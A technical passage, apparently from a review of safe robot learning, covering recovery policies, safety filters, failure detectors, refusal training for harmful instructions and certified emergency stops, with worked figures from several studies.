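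Like other discounted limits, this one loosens as the attempt goes on. At step 10, γ^t is 0.35, so a pessimistic cost of 0.7 adds just 0.24 and the learning policy keeps control. To limit the actual number of contacts, an engineer has to set a lower budget or a discount factor closer to 1.

The learning policy trains on attempts simulated by the ensemble. Each simulated attempt ends where the cautious policy would take over, and the learning policy receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would still earn. If that estimate is 5, the learning policy gains by avoiding the takeover only when it can safely earn more than 5 itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the ensemble's networks disagree. Data from those places reduce the ensemble's uncertainty, so the cautious policy needs to intervene less often in later attempts.

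Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that:

- the cautious policy meets the limit under every model of the robot that the initial knowledge allows;
- the robot's true behaviour always lies within the range that the uncertainty estimate covers;
- random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution and are independent from step to step;
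- the robot's behaviour, the reward and the cost all vary smoothly, within known bounds.

The last assumption is doubtful for hard contact, because a gripper stops abruptly when it reaches a wall. The practical version also assumes that disagreement between neural networks is a good measure of their error. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, and the cautious policy would then take over too late.

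The race car was a demanding test because both its controls and the motion-capture measurements were delayed. Its cautious policy came from a simulator based on physical equations. The car stayed within the cost limit in all five runs, which supports the practical method on one task but can't confirm a high-probability guarantee.

### Failure-Aware RL on a real arm

*Failure-Aware RL* applies the same idea to fine-tuning on a real Franka arm. The arm had to push an object, which the researchers treated as fragile, around a wall. It also had to push an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and to kick a ball across uneven turf without sending it out of bounds.

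Its world model estimates the discounted risk that the next few steps will lead to a failure that needs human help. The recovery policy learned from demonstrations of escaping near-failures, and it stays frozen during online learning because there are too few failures to train it on.

For each task, an operator spent 10 to 20 minutes on each of three kinds of demonstration: doing the task, recovering from trouble and failing. The total of 30 to 60 minutes is modest, but the operator had to make the robot fail on purpose, which is less acceptable when the failure breaks a gripper than when a ball rolls off the turf.

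Over 50 training episodes per task, the arm had 73.1% fewer failures on average with the recovery policy than with the same kind of fine-tuning alone. Each time step in a failed state counts as a failure, so a ball that stays out of bounds for several steps may count several times, and the number of accidents may not have fallen by the same percentage.

The average rewards per episode before and after fine-tuning were as follows.

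| Task | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile object and wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Ball within bounds | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

*Failure-Aware RL* reports an 11.3% gain in performance, which matches the average improvement of the runs with the recovery policy over their own starting rewards. By the same calculation, the runs without it improved by 15%, though from lower starting points. The runs with the recovery policy finished ahead on two tasks and slightly behind on the third, and rewards varied a lot between trials. The results suggest that the recovery policy did little harm to learning, but they don't show that it sped up learning.

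In simulated versions of such tasks, replacing the world model with Recovery RL's critic raised the number of failed episodes by between 14% and 92%, depending on the task. Replacing the recovery policy with a planner that searched for safe actions raised it by between 11% and 130%. Both increases were largest for the rolling ball. The full method still had between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes per task in a million steps.

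### How takeovers distort learning

Takeovers change the training data, because some of the actions don't come from the policy that is learning. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and it assumes that the current policy chose the action. For example, a walking robot's learning policy might always step forward when the robot leans, while the recovery policy always steps back. If the log records the step back as the learning policy's choice, PPO adjusts that policy for a situation that the recovery policy controls. The same network chooses the robot's steps in other situations, so the adjustment can make those steps worse.

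Recovery RL records the action the task policy proposed, not the one the robot carried out. In effect, the recovery policy becomes part of the environment, and the task policy learns what happens when it proposes a dangerous action. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded. *SafeExplorer* accepts the practice for Recovery RL's own algorithm, which can learn from another policy's data, but argues that it causes bias when used with PPO. How strong this objection is probably depends on what triggers a takeover. If the trigger depends only on the robot's state, the proposed action can't affect what follows, so any false credit it receives should average out over many attempts and leave mostly noise.

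A standard correction, importance sampling, weights each action by the learning policy's probability of choosing it divided by the recovery policy's. If the learning policy would take an action 1% of the time and the recovery policy 50% of the time, the weight is 0.02. But many recovery controllers always choose the same action in a given state, so they have no probability density over continuous actions and the ratio is undefined. When *SafeExplorer* added randomness to the recovery policy to make the ratio computable, the variance of the updates was up to 13 orders of magnitude higher than with its own method.

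Their method leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t m_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right) R\right].$$

Here m_t is 1 when the learning policy is in control and 0 when the recovery policy is, and R is the total reward of the attempt. R includes rewards from during and after a takeover, so a step that leads to a fall still counts against the learning policy. The formula gives an unbiased gradient estimate for the performance of the two controllers together, although the full algorithm adds approximations.

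During training, a successful recovery earns no reward, and the state where it began is assigned the value of the state where it ended, discounted once for each step of the recovery. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 5-step recovery keeps about 95% of that value, while a 159-step recovery, the average length for one of the simulated robots, keeps about 20%. This discourages long recoveries even without an explicit penalty. The policy being trained also learns to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

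All the tests took place in simulation. The table gives the average number of falls over ten training runs, next to the falls during the recovery policy's training.

| Simulated robot | Plain PPO | SafeExplorer | Training the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, which moves in a vertical plane | 3,899 | 15 | 168 |
| Ant, with four legs | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 |
| Unitree Go1, with four legs | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 |

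SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21. Counting the falls from training the recovery policy lowers these factors to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. The larger factors apply if someone already has a recovery policy or can train one in simulation, and the smaller ones apply if all the training happens on the same hardware. The Go1 still fell 830 times in about 44 hours of simulated motion, or roughly 19 times an hour, which is far too often for most real robots.

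The mathematical correction probably accounts for only part of the improvement. It gave the lowest reward of any variant on HalfCheetah when used with an ordinary learned critic. Another version treated recovery actions as if the policy had chosen them. Its rewards on HalfCheetah and the Go1 were similar to or higher than the full method's, but it fell 3.4 to 11 times as often across the three robots. However, these two versions differ in several ways. On the Ant, where the recovery policy often failed, only the version that imitated successful recoveries reached the target reward in all ten runs.

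### When a recovery controller makes things worse

*SafeExplorer* also compared recovery controllers of different quality on another simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D, keeping the switching rule the same. It measured each controller's quality beforehand as the share of falling robots the controller could save.

| Recovery controller | Falls during training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
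| Saves 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

One recovery controller saved 72% of falling robots, but using it tripled the number of falls, and the robot barely learned to walk. A likely reason is that the controller also took over when the robot would have regained its balance anyway. Suppose a robot meets the condition for a takeover ten times, and its own policy would have regained balance in nine of those cases. Without a recovery controller, it falls once. With a controller that fails in 28% of takeovers, it falls 2.8 times on average, and with one that fails in 3%, it falls 0.3 times. In this example, a recovery controller helps only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. The break-even point rises as the learning policy improves, so a controller that helps early in training may do harm later.

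The researchers recommend testing a recovery controller before using it. In their test, they let the robot walk without help, recorded 200 states from moments when it crossed the trigger and was about to fall, and started the recovery controller from each one. The share of falls the controller prevented predicted the outcome of training, but the reward it had earned in its own training did not. On hardware, an engineer could run a similar test with the robot on a support frame, or with a soft replica of the bin wall. The test should use states and speeds that the learning policy actually reaches.

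Even a good recovery controller can make a weak policy look better than it is. Switching off the 97% controller cut the Walker2D's reward from 636 to 260. Without its recovery controller, the final Go1 policy averaged 0.39 falls per episode of at most ten seconds. Anyone who removes the recovery controller after training therefore deploys a system that nobody trained or tested as a whole.

### Switching too early or too late

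A recovery policy has to take over while recovery is still possible, before the state becomes what Hans and colleagues call supercritical. The trigger also has to allow for the time between checks. *Failure-Aware RL*'s system ran at about 5 checks a second. If an arm moves at 0.5 m/s, it can travel 10 cm between checks and needs another 2.5 cm to brake at 5 m/s², so the recovery policy has to take over at least 12.5 cm from a wall. If late-phase fine-tuning doubles the speed, this distance grows to 30 cm, and a trigger that worked early in training may then fire too late.

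Switching earlier would fix this, but it would give the learning policy less practice near the limit. This matters most when the task must be done near the limit. Plugging in a cable requires contact, and a four-legged robot balancing on two legs must hold a posture that would look like the start of a fall in ordinary walking. If the trigger is too strict, the recovery policy will put the other two feet down every time, and the robot will never learn to balance.

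Walker2D shows part of this trade-off. Its trigger measured how far the robot was from standing upright, on a scale where 1 meant a fall. The trigger threshold started close to upright in every run and moved further from it during training, by a different amount in each setting.

| How far the trigger moved outwards | Falls during training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9,634 | 636 |
| 0.4 | 17,722 | 333 |
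| 0.8 | 29,984 | 283 |
| No recovery policy | 37,954 | 848 |

Switching to the recovery policy earliest prevented the most falls, but the reward was 25% lower than without a recovery policy. Later switching prevented fewer falls and also gave lower rewards, so leaving the learning policy in control for longer did not necessarily help it learn.

Moving the trigger outwards during training makes sense on hardware, because it restricts the learning policy most when that policy is least skilled. An engineer would still have to check the recovery policy's success rate at each new trigger setting, because each one leaves less time and space to recover.

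A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. An earlier version for Walker2D combined height loss and tilt into one distance without rescaling them. A robot that collapsed straight down reached a distance of at most about 0.55, but the trigger threshold rose well above that during training. As a result, 61% of the falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never took over. The researchers fixed this by dividing each quantity by the amount that counted as a fall. At the bin, a trigger based only on distance to the wall would similarly fail to activate for a gripper descending too fast towards the floor.

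### When stopping makes the robot fall

Stopping is often a reasonable fallback for an arm on a fixed base because the brakes hold it in place, although it may still be pressing on something. A walking robot that freezes in mid-step falls over, so it has to keep moving to stay safe while it is balancing. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier safe-learning method for assuming an emergency stop that works in any state, as if it could "stop time".

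Google's robot shows what a useful fallback looks like. When it started to fall while balancing on two legs, it put its lifted legs down and outwards to widen its base. Yang explains that the trigger set drew on capturability theory, which works out where a robot must place its feet to come to rest. In the simplest model, the foot has to land at a distance of

$$x = v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the forward speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.9 m, a speed of 1 m/s requires a step of about 30 cm, and 2 m/s requires about 61 cm. If the leg can't reach that far in time, one step won't save the robot.

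There is very little time to decide. If the centre of mass is at rest 5 cm beyond the edge of the feet and the robot does nothing, in the same model it will be 13.5 cm beyond the edge after half a second. A supervisor who takes that long to react would face a much harder problem than an automatic controller would.

Once no step can prevent a fall, the controller has to limit the damage. None of the recovery methods above trains a robot to do this, and SafeExplorer's totals count a gentle fall the same as a violent one. A humanoid could bend its knees to lower its centre of mass, turn away from people, and land on padded parts instead of its head or hands. Suppose the robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass ends up 0.2 m above the floor. If its centre of mass starts at 0.9 m, the fall releases about 412 joules. If the legs first lower it to 0.5 m and absorb the energy from that movement,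 the remaining fall releases about 177 joules, or 43% as much. Both are far more than the 2.5 joules of the fast arm collision in the earlier example.

The robot has to start bending early, since even free fall over those 40 cm takes 0.29 seconds. It also has to detect where people are, because a humanoid 1.7 m tall can hit anyone within about that distance. Engineers can simulate falls, but the result depends heavily on impact forces, which simulators model poorly. Trials on hardware would need padding, a cleared area and a robot that can survive them.

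A falling controller can also start a controlled fall when a step could still have kept the robot upright. Suppose a humanoid stumbles 100 times and no step could save it in 10 of those cases. If the controller also starts a fall in 9 of the other 90, the robot falls 19 times instead of 10. Total damage then decreases only if a controlled fall does less than about 53% of the damage of an uncontrolled one. If damage is proportional to energy, bending the knees first would barely meet that threshold.

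## Deployment: checking actions and stopping the robot

A deployed robot makes most of its mistakes when nobody is beside it, so software and hardware have to catch them. A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, and passes, corrects or replaces it. A failure detector monitors the whole attempt and raises an alarm when the task seems to be going wrong. A certified stop halts the robot when a separate sensor detects a person or another hazard, regardless of what the policy commands.

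### A speed limit that depends on distance

A filter that let the arm move freely up to the edge of a forbidden zone would act too late, because the arm needs room to brake. A control barrier function slows it down gradually. The engineer defines a safety margin h, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the forbidden zone. The filter then requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

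so the margin may shrink no faster than a constant α times its current size.

Suppose the gripper must stay at least 0.10 m from the bin wall and α is 2 per second. At a distance of 0.30 m, h is 0.20 m and the gripper may approach at up to 0.4 m/s. At 0.15 m, h is 0.05 m and the limit is 0.1 m/s. A gripper that always moves at the limit takes 0.69 seconds to get from 0.30 m to 0.15 m, and in theory never reaches 0.10 m.

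The filter changes the policy's command as little as it can. With a single constraint, the correction has a simple formula, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use to avoid solving an optimisation problem at every step:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{\max(0,\; b - a^\top v)}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a, \qquad a = \nabla h, \quad b = -\alpha h.$$

Here v is the velocity the policy commands, and a points away from the wall. If the gripper is 0.15 m from the wall and the policy commands 0.3 m/s towards it and 0.2 m/s along it, the filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.1 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The gripper therefore keeps moving along the wall instead of stopping.

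The robot also has to be able to brake fast enough to stay within the limit. A gripper moving at the limit decelerates at α times its speed. With α = 2, that is 0.8 m/s² at 0.4 m/s, which is easy for an arm that can brake at 5 m/s². With α = 20, the limit at 0.30 m would be 4 m/s and the arm would have to brake at 80 m/s². The interval between commands also restricts α. At ten commands a second, α = 2 lets each command use up at most 20% of the margin, but α = 15 would let one command use up 150% of it and put the gripper inside the zone.

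The filter depends on accurate measurements. If the camera places the wall 3 cm too far away, the gripper can come within 7 cm of it. People are harder to avoid because they move. If a hand 0.30 m away approaches the gripper at 0.5 m/s, the margin shrinks faster than the permitted 0.4 m/s even when the arm stands still, so the arm has to retreat at 0.1 m/s. For this, the filter needs the hand's speed and the arm needs free space behind it.

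### Action masking with X-Safe

A formula for the margin is easy to write for one gripper and one flat wall, but much harder to find for a seven-joint arm, which can also hit things with its elbow or forearm. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses random sampling instead. Before each action, it draws 1,024 sets of joint angles near the current ones and checks in a physics simulator which of them would put the arm in collision. If too many would, it finds the last collision-free point on the way to each collision, places flat boundaries there and samples again inside the smaller region. It accepts the region once a statistical test indicates, with 99.5% confidence, that at most 2% of it is in collision.

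Action masking then shrinks the policy's range of actions to fit this region. Suppose the largest permitted joint movement in the proposed direction is 10 milliradians, but the safe region ends at 4. X-Safe multiplies every action in that direction by 0.4, so a movement of 10 becomes 4, and a movement of 3, which was already safe, becomes 1.2. The arm slows down near obstacles but keeps its direction. Beaudin and colleagues prefer this to cutting unsafe actions back to the boundary, which would often leave the arm operating just short of a collision.

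If no region passes the test within 12 rounds, a fallback controller moves the joints towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the last region tested. It acted on about 4% of steps in simulation. When the researchers replaced it with a plain stop, the success rate fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck beside obstacles. The formal guarantee doesn't cover the fallback's movements because the region it uses has failed the test.

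| Test | Safeguard | Success | Collisions | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Franka arm, can among clutter | None | 73.3% | 31.3% of steps | 911 steps |
| The same | RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% of steps | 1,245 steps |
| The same | X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% of steps | 1,057 steps |
| Real xArm7, obstacle in the usual path | None | 52% | All 25 runs | 53.7 s |
| The same | X-Safe | 44% | None of 25 runs | 96.6 s |

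RAIL is an earlier safeguard that corrects a planned sequence only when it would lead to a collision. X-Safe intervened more often than RAIL, on 54.2% of steps compared with 22.5%, but reduced performance less. On the real arm, successful runs took nearly twice as long with X-Safe. Some of its failed runs ended with the policy repeatedly pushing towards the obstacle and the fallback pushing back.

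The measured collision rates are better evidence of safety than the formal guarantee. The paper reports collisions in 0.02% of steps in its text and 0.04% in its table, both far below the guarantee's 2% limit. That limit applies to the volume of the safe region, so a policy that always headed for the part where collisions happen could collide in more than 2% of steps. The paper's formula also requires about 2,100 samples with these settings, if its logarithm is natural, but the experiments used 1,024. On hardware, 25 runs had no collisions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% of runs. Another 20 runs, in which a camera estimated the obstacle's position, also had no collisions.

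X-Safe assumes that obstacles barely move, and it treats every object as stationary while it checks an action. It also needs each object's shape and position. In one demonstration, an obstacle appeared partway through, and X-Safe blocked the direct path once the system had detected the obstacle. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving people to future work, so a technician who reaches into the bin needs other protection.

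A learned critic can check actions when no suitable collision model is available. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) adds one to a frozen policy. The system slightly corrects the policy's action when the predicted risk is moderate and switches to a recovery policy when the risk is high. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the number of collision-free attempts rose from 9 to 130 out of 150. In a large simulated maze, the share of episodes with a collision fell only from 65.3% to 41.3%, which would still be unacceptable for a real robot.

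### Should the filter stay on after training?

A policy can come to depend on a filter, just as it can on human help or a recovery controller. Suppose the policy always commands the arm at the bin to move at 1 m/s towards the part, and the filter slows the arm near the wall. The attempts succeed, so training gives the policy no incentive to brake. If an engineer later removes the filter, the gripper hits the wall at 1 m/s.

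*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) measured how often such dependence develops. The researchers trained 880 policies on three simulated tasks, then tested them with and without run time assurance, their term for a component that overrides unsafe commands. The table shows averages for PPO with one type of backup controller.

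| Task | Penalty for each override in training | Success, overrides on | Success, overrides off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking a spacecraft in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking a spacecraft in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking a spacecraft in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking a spacecraft in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

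Policies sometimes came to depend on overrides, and the random seed partly determined which ones did. Penalising overrides made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. In the docking task, the penalty was only 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for success, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of its size to later work. The most consistently good policies were trained without overrides and were penalised for actual violations. This approach is reasonable in a simulator, but a real arm would have accidents during training.

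The argument for removing the filter at deployment is that a robot may be unable to sense or compute what the filter needs. Yang, Werner and colleagues train a policy in simulation with a filter, then run the policy alone on a Unitree G1 humanoid, where position estimates are noisy and computing time is short. Their most convincing example is stair climbing, where the margin h was the distance from the swinging foot to the next stair. A simulator can supply that distance exactly, but the real robot climbed without a terrain sensor, so it couldn't have run a filter based on that margin.

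To stop the policy from relying on the filter, they add a reward term that penalises each correction:

$$r_{\text{CBF}} = \min(a^\top v - b,\; 0) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - v_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

When the policy commands 0.3 m/s towards the wall and the limit is 0.1 m/s, the first term is −0.2. With σ = 0.5, the remaining terms add about −0.15, so the total is about −0.35 before weighting. A command within the limit receives no penalty.

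Yang, Werner and colleagues tested the parts separately on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

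The policy trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy that never had one. The reward term seems to have accounted for most of the policy's safety without the filter, since the gap between 91.9% and 92.7% could easily be chance. The filter prevented violations during training, and it seemed to help when the robot's movement was noisy, where success was 91.7% with both the filter and the reward term and 87.6% with the reward term alone. But the policy trained with both still failed about seven times as often once the filter was off.

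The physical G1 avoided obstacles when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, on which the comparison policy stumbled. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or a collision rate. The new stair training also changed the rewards for foot height and foot force, which may explain some of the improvement.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping the same filter in training and deployment. In the paper's game, four-legged Unitree Go2 robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter is trained first, against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The task policy is then trained with the filter in place, so it learns which of its actions the filter will change and can choose tactics that avoid corrections.

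The paper proves that if both players have perfect filters, the best policies in the filtered game have no weakness that a safe opponent could exploit. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and never changes a safe one, which no learned filter can be expected to do. The experiments are therefore more relevant to an engineer than the theorem is.

In simulation, the filtered policy won 76.5% of games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Adding the filter to four other policies after training raised their share of games without a violation by 3 to 22 percentage points. Their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed far below 76.5%. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut the win rate of the strongest of the four policies from 68.1% to 46.0% and didn't improve its safety.

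A real Go2 then played against a person, ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. It scored in 7 attacks and held the person off in 7 defences, with violations in 3 of the 20 trials. The best comparison policy scored in 5 attacks and held the person off in 6 defences, with 6 violations. There were few trials, and the comparison policies ran without a filter, so the results support the method as a whole but don't isolate the benefit of training with a filter.

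The experimental results conflict less than the recommendations. Yang, Werner and colleagues also got their best result with the filter on, and Wu and colleagues never tested their policy with it off. Removing the filter makes sense when the robot can't measure what the filter needs, as on the stairs. Otherwise the evidence favours training with the filter, penalising its corrections and leaving it on during deployment. The penalty gives some protection if a sensor drops out. An engineer can switch the filter off in simulation to measure how much the policy still depends on it.

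### Failure detectors

The task can fail even when every action passes the filter. For example, the arm may repeatedly grasp beside the part without touching the wall. Failure detectors check for such problems and differ mainly in what they measure.

*SAFE* (2025) uses the internal features of a VLA to score the likelihood of failure. Other detectors examine the planned actions. A VLA usually replans before finishing its last plan, so successive plans overlap. If one plan moves left and the next moves right over the same steps, the policy is probably uncertain. Very small movements suggest that it is stuck. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a test for erratic plans with a vision-language model that checks for steady but useless behaviour. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts the outcome of the proposed action, so it can give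 a warning before the robot acts.

The way training data is labelled affects when a failure detector raises the alarm. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) points out that SAFE labels every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, including the normal start. If the arm works properly for eight seconds and then drops the part, the detector learns to treat those eight seconds as a warning sign. Alarms can then come too early or too late. Labelling every moment by hand would take too long, so Ma and colleagues first train the detector on signals from the planned actions, then have people label only the attempts it is least certain about. They report better detection for three VLAs, all in simulation.

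The detector also needs a threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets it at the highest score seen in 19 successful runs. A new successful run of the same kind is as likely as any of the 19 to have the highest score of all 20, so the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 20. This reasoning fails if the new run differs from the old ones, for example because the lighting has changed. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust to such changes by training and calibrating them on deliberately altered scenes.

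Late-phase fine-tuning makes real failures rare, so even a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the arm makes 240 attempts an hour, 1% of them fail, and the detector catches 90% of the failures. It raises about 2 correct alarms and 12 false ones every hour. Combining detectors can increase the number of false alarms. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm when either of two scores crosses its threshold. This catches more failures, but if each score has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could reach 10%.

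Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, work out when acting on alarms is worthwhile. If an alarm makes the robot stop, reset and try again, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,S}{E},$$

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that the detector catches, S is the average cost saved by stopping such a failure early, and E is the extra cost of a false alarm. Suppose 5% of attempts fail, each failure normally runs for 30 seconds, and the detector catches them all after 10. This saves 20 seconds per failure. If resetting takes a minute and a good attempt takes 10 seconds, a false alarm halfway through costs about 70 extra seconds. The acceptable rate is then only 1.5%.

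In the simulated tests, even a detector that noticed every failure immediately saved time only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0–3.3%. One real monitor, tuned for a 5% rate, lost more time than never intervening. The calculation counted only wasted time, not damage, because every failure in these tests was an attempt that ran out of time. If each failure at the bin also caused ten minutes of repairs that an early stop would prevent, the acceptable false-alarm rate would rise from 1.5% to about 32%. An engineer should therefore set a more sensitive threshold for failures that can hurt people or break equipment than for failed grasps.

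A correct alarm can still be useless if no good response is available. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the simulator to saved moments in failed attempts, then either let the policy continue or ran a fixed recovery movement first. In one set of 66 failures, by a cautious estimate, continuing had at least an even chance of success from some saved moment in 14. Adding the recovery movement as an option raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response had an even chance at any saved moment. In some other conditions, the recovery movement made success less likely.

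Published detection rates can include alarms that come too late to prevent harm. The surgical-robot study counts any alarm after the start of a failure as a detection, however late it comes. Suppose a detector scores each new plan, and the arm carries out five actions per plan at ten commands a second. The detector then runs twice a second, so a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm between checks. Such a detector can notice repeated failed grasps but is too slow to prevent most collisions.

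### When the instruction itself is harmful

Collision filters and failure detectors are unlikely to catch a robot that successfully carries out a harmful request. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements, but one task in each pair is harmful, such as putting a power bank on a stove instead of a tray. If a model completes the harmless task and refuses the harmful one, the refusal must be a response to the situation, because the model has the skill to do both.

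They fine-tuned the VLA π0 on harmless tasks only and ran it on a real Franka arm for 100 trials per instruction. They used a soft mannequin in place of the baby and safe substitutes for the real hazards. In a second version, half of the training examples were refusals, in which the arm starts to approach and then returns to its home position.

| Task family | Harmless version completed, before → after refusal training | Harmful version completed, before → after |
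|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% → 83% | 82% → 0% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33% → 33% | 25% → 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% → 55% | 33% → 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% → 31% | 17% → 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% → 35% | 41% → 0% |
| Average | 46.0% → 47.4% | 39.6% → 0.4% |

Without refusal training, the arm completed the harmful task almost as often as the harmless one. Refusal training reduced harmful completions from 198 of 500 trials to 2 and, on average, changed the amount of useful work little.

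Completion rates can make an unskilled model look safe, so in simulation the researchers also recorded whether the robot reached the point just before irreversible harm. Before refusal training, π0 completed 33% of harmful tasks but reached this point in 61%. Afterwards, the figures were 4% and 6%. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked and sounded alike. The refusal examples came from the same set of scenarios as the tests, so the results provide little evidence about hazards outside that set.

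Chen, Gao and colleagues also tried a separate vision-language model that could keep the arm still if it judged a task hazardous. It recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a ring. It also wrongly flagged a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category. A robot with a narrow job is safer if it accepts only a fixed list of instructions, so that the arm at the bin, for example, would reject a request to put something on a stove.

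### Why a learned monitor can't replace a certified stop

To certify a stop function, an engineer assesses the whole chain from the sensor to the brakes against a safety standard. When a hand interrupts the light beam across the bin, for example, a safety controller stops the motors without involving the computer that runs the policy. A learned monitor lacks this independence if it uses the policy's cameras or, like SAFE, the policy's own features, because a smeared lens can then cause errors in both.

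Suppose the policy makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of such errors. If the misses are independent of the cause of the error, one error goes undetected every 100,000 hours. If half of the errors come from a fault that also causes the monitor to miss them, one goes undetected about every 2,000 hours.

It is hard to establish a monitor's reliability by testing alone. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without such a failure, or roughly 340 years on one arm. For a simple circuit, engineers can instead analyse how each part fails and add a second channel that takes over if the first fails, but nobody can yet analyse a large neural network in this way.

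A stop also needs a known worst-case reaction time. Speed-and-separation monitoring, an established method for industrial robots, keeps people far enough away for the robot to stop before they reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + s_b + C,$$

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the reaction time, t_b and s_b are the braking time and distance, and C allows for sensor error and reach. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 0.5 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s², and C is 0.2 m. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the minimum distance is about 0.6 m. With a monitor that takes 0.5 seconds, it is about 1.4 m. If a busy computer occasionally delays the answer by another second, the robot needs a further 2.1 m. When contact is part of the job, the force and pressure limits for people apply instead.

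Learned monitors are still useful on top of a certified stop, because a light beam can't recognise a jammed part or a harmful instruction. According to Business Report, Nvidia is developing Halos, a humanoid safety framework that uses redundant systems and sensors outside the robot so that one system can intervene if another interprets the scene incorrectly. The article gives no test results.

Stopping a mobile robot is more complicated because its braking distance depends on the floor, the load and the speed of the base. An emergency stop usually cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot such as a humanoid falls over without power. It needs a stop that keeps the balance controller running while the robot comes to rest or lowers itself to the floor. The protected area also has to cover everywhere the robot could fall.

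ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Anyone deploying a humanoid should check the status of that work and not assume that a stop function certified for a fixed arm will be safe on a legged robot. Until the humanoid has a stop function designed for a balancing robot, the cautious choice is to keep people out of the area it could fall into.

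## Testing before release and updating robots in service

A certified stop limits the harm a bad policy can do, but somebody still has to decide whether the policy is good enough to release. Before testing, the engineer freezes the network's weights and switches off the exploration noise so that the policy stays the same throughout. The test uses the same safety filter, stiffness, force threshold and playback speed that the robot will have at work. If an engineer later raises the playback speed from 60 to 90 frames a second, the robot will be working at a speed that nobody tested.

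### Testing under working conditions

Humanoid trains its policies on larger processors and runs them on a small computer inside the robot. The two differ in numerical precision and code, so a policy with identical weights gives slightly different actions on each. A release test should therefore run on the robot's own computer, with the software that will ship.

Tests should also vary the scene. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a review of 89 works, cites evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small scene changes. At the bin, the test should include oily parts, a nearly empty bin, evening light and a worn gripper, in roughly the proportions the robot will meet at work.

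Testing should also cover more than one robot. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, policies trained on human corrections from a single robot sometimes performed worse on two other robots than they had before that training. The researchers suspect that these policies had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

Safety violations need their own count. Suppose the arm makes 3,000 test attempts with these results:

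| | No hard contact | Hard contact |
|---|---|---|
| Part lifted | 2,934 | 6 |
| Part not lifted | 57 | 3 |

The success rate is 98% and the rate of hard contacts is 0.3%. Six of the nine hard contacts happened in successful attempts, so an engineer who reviewed only the failures would miss most of them.

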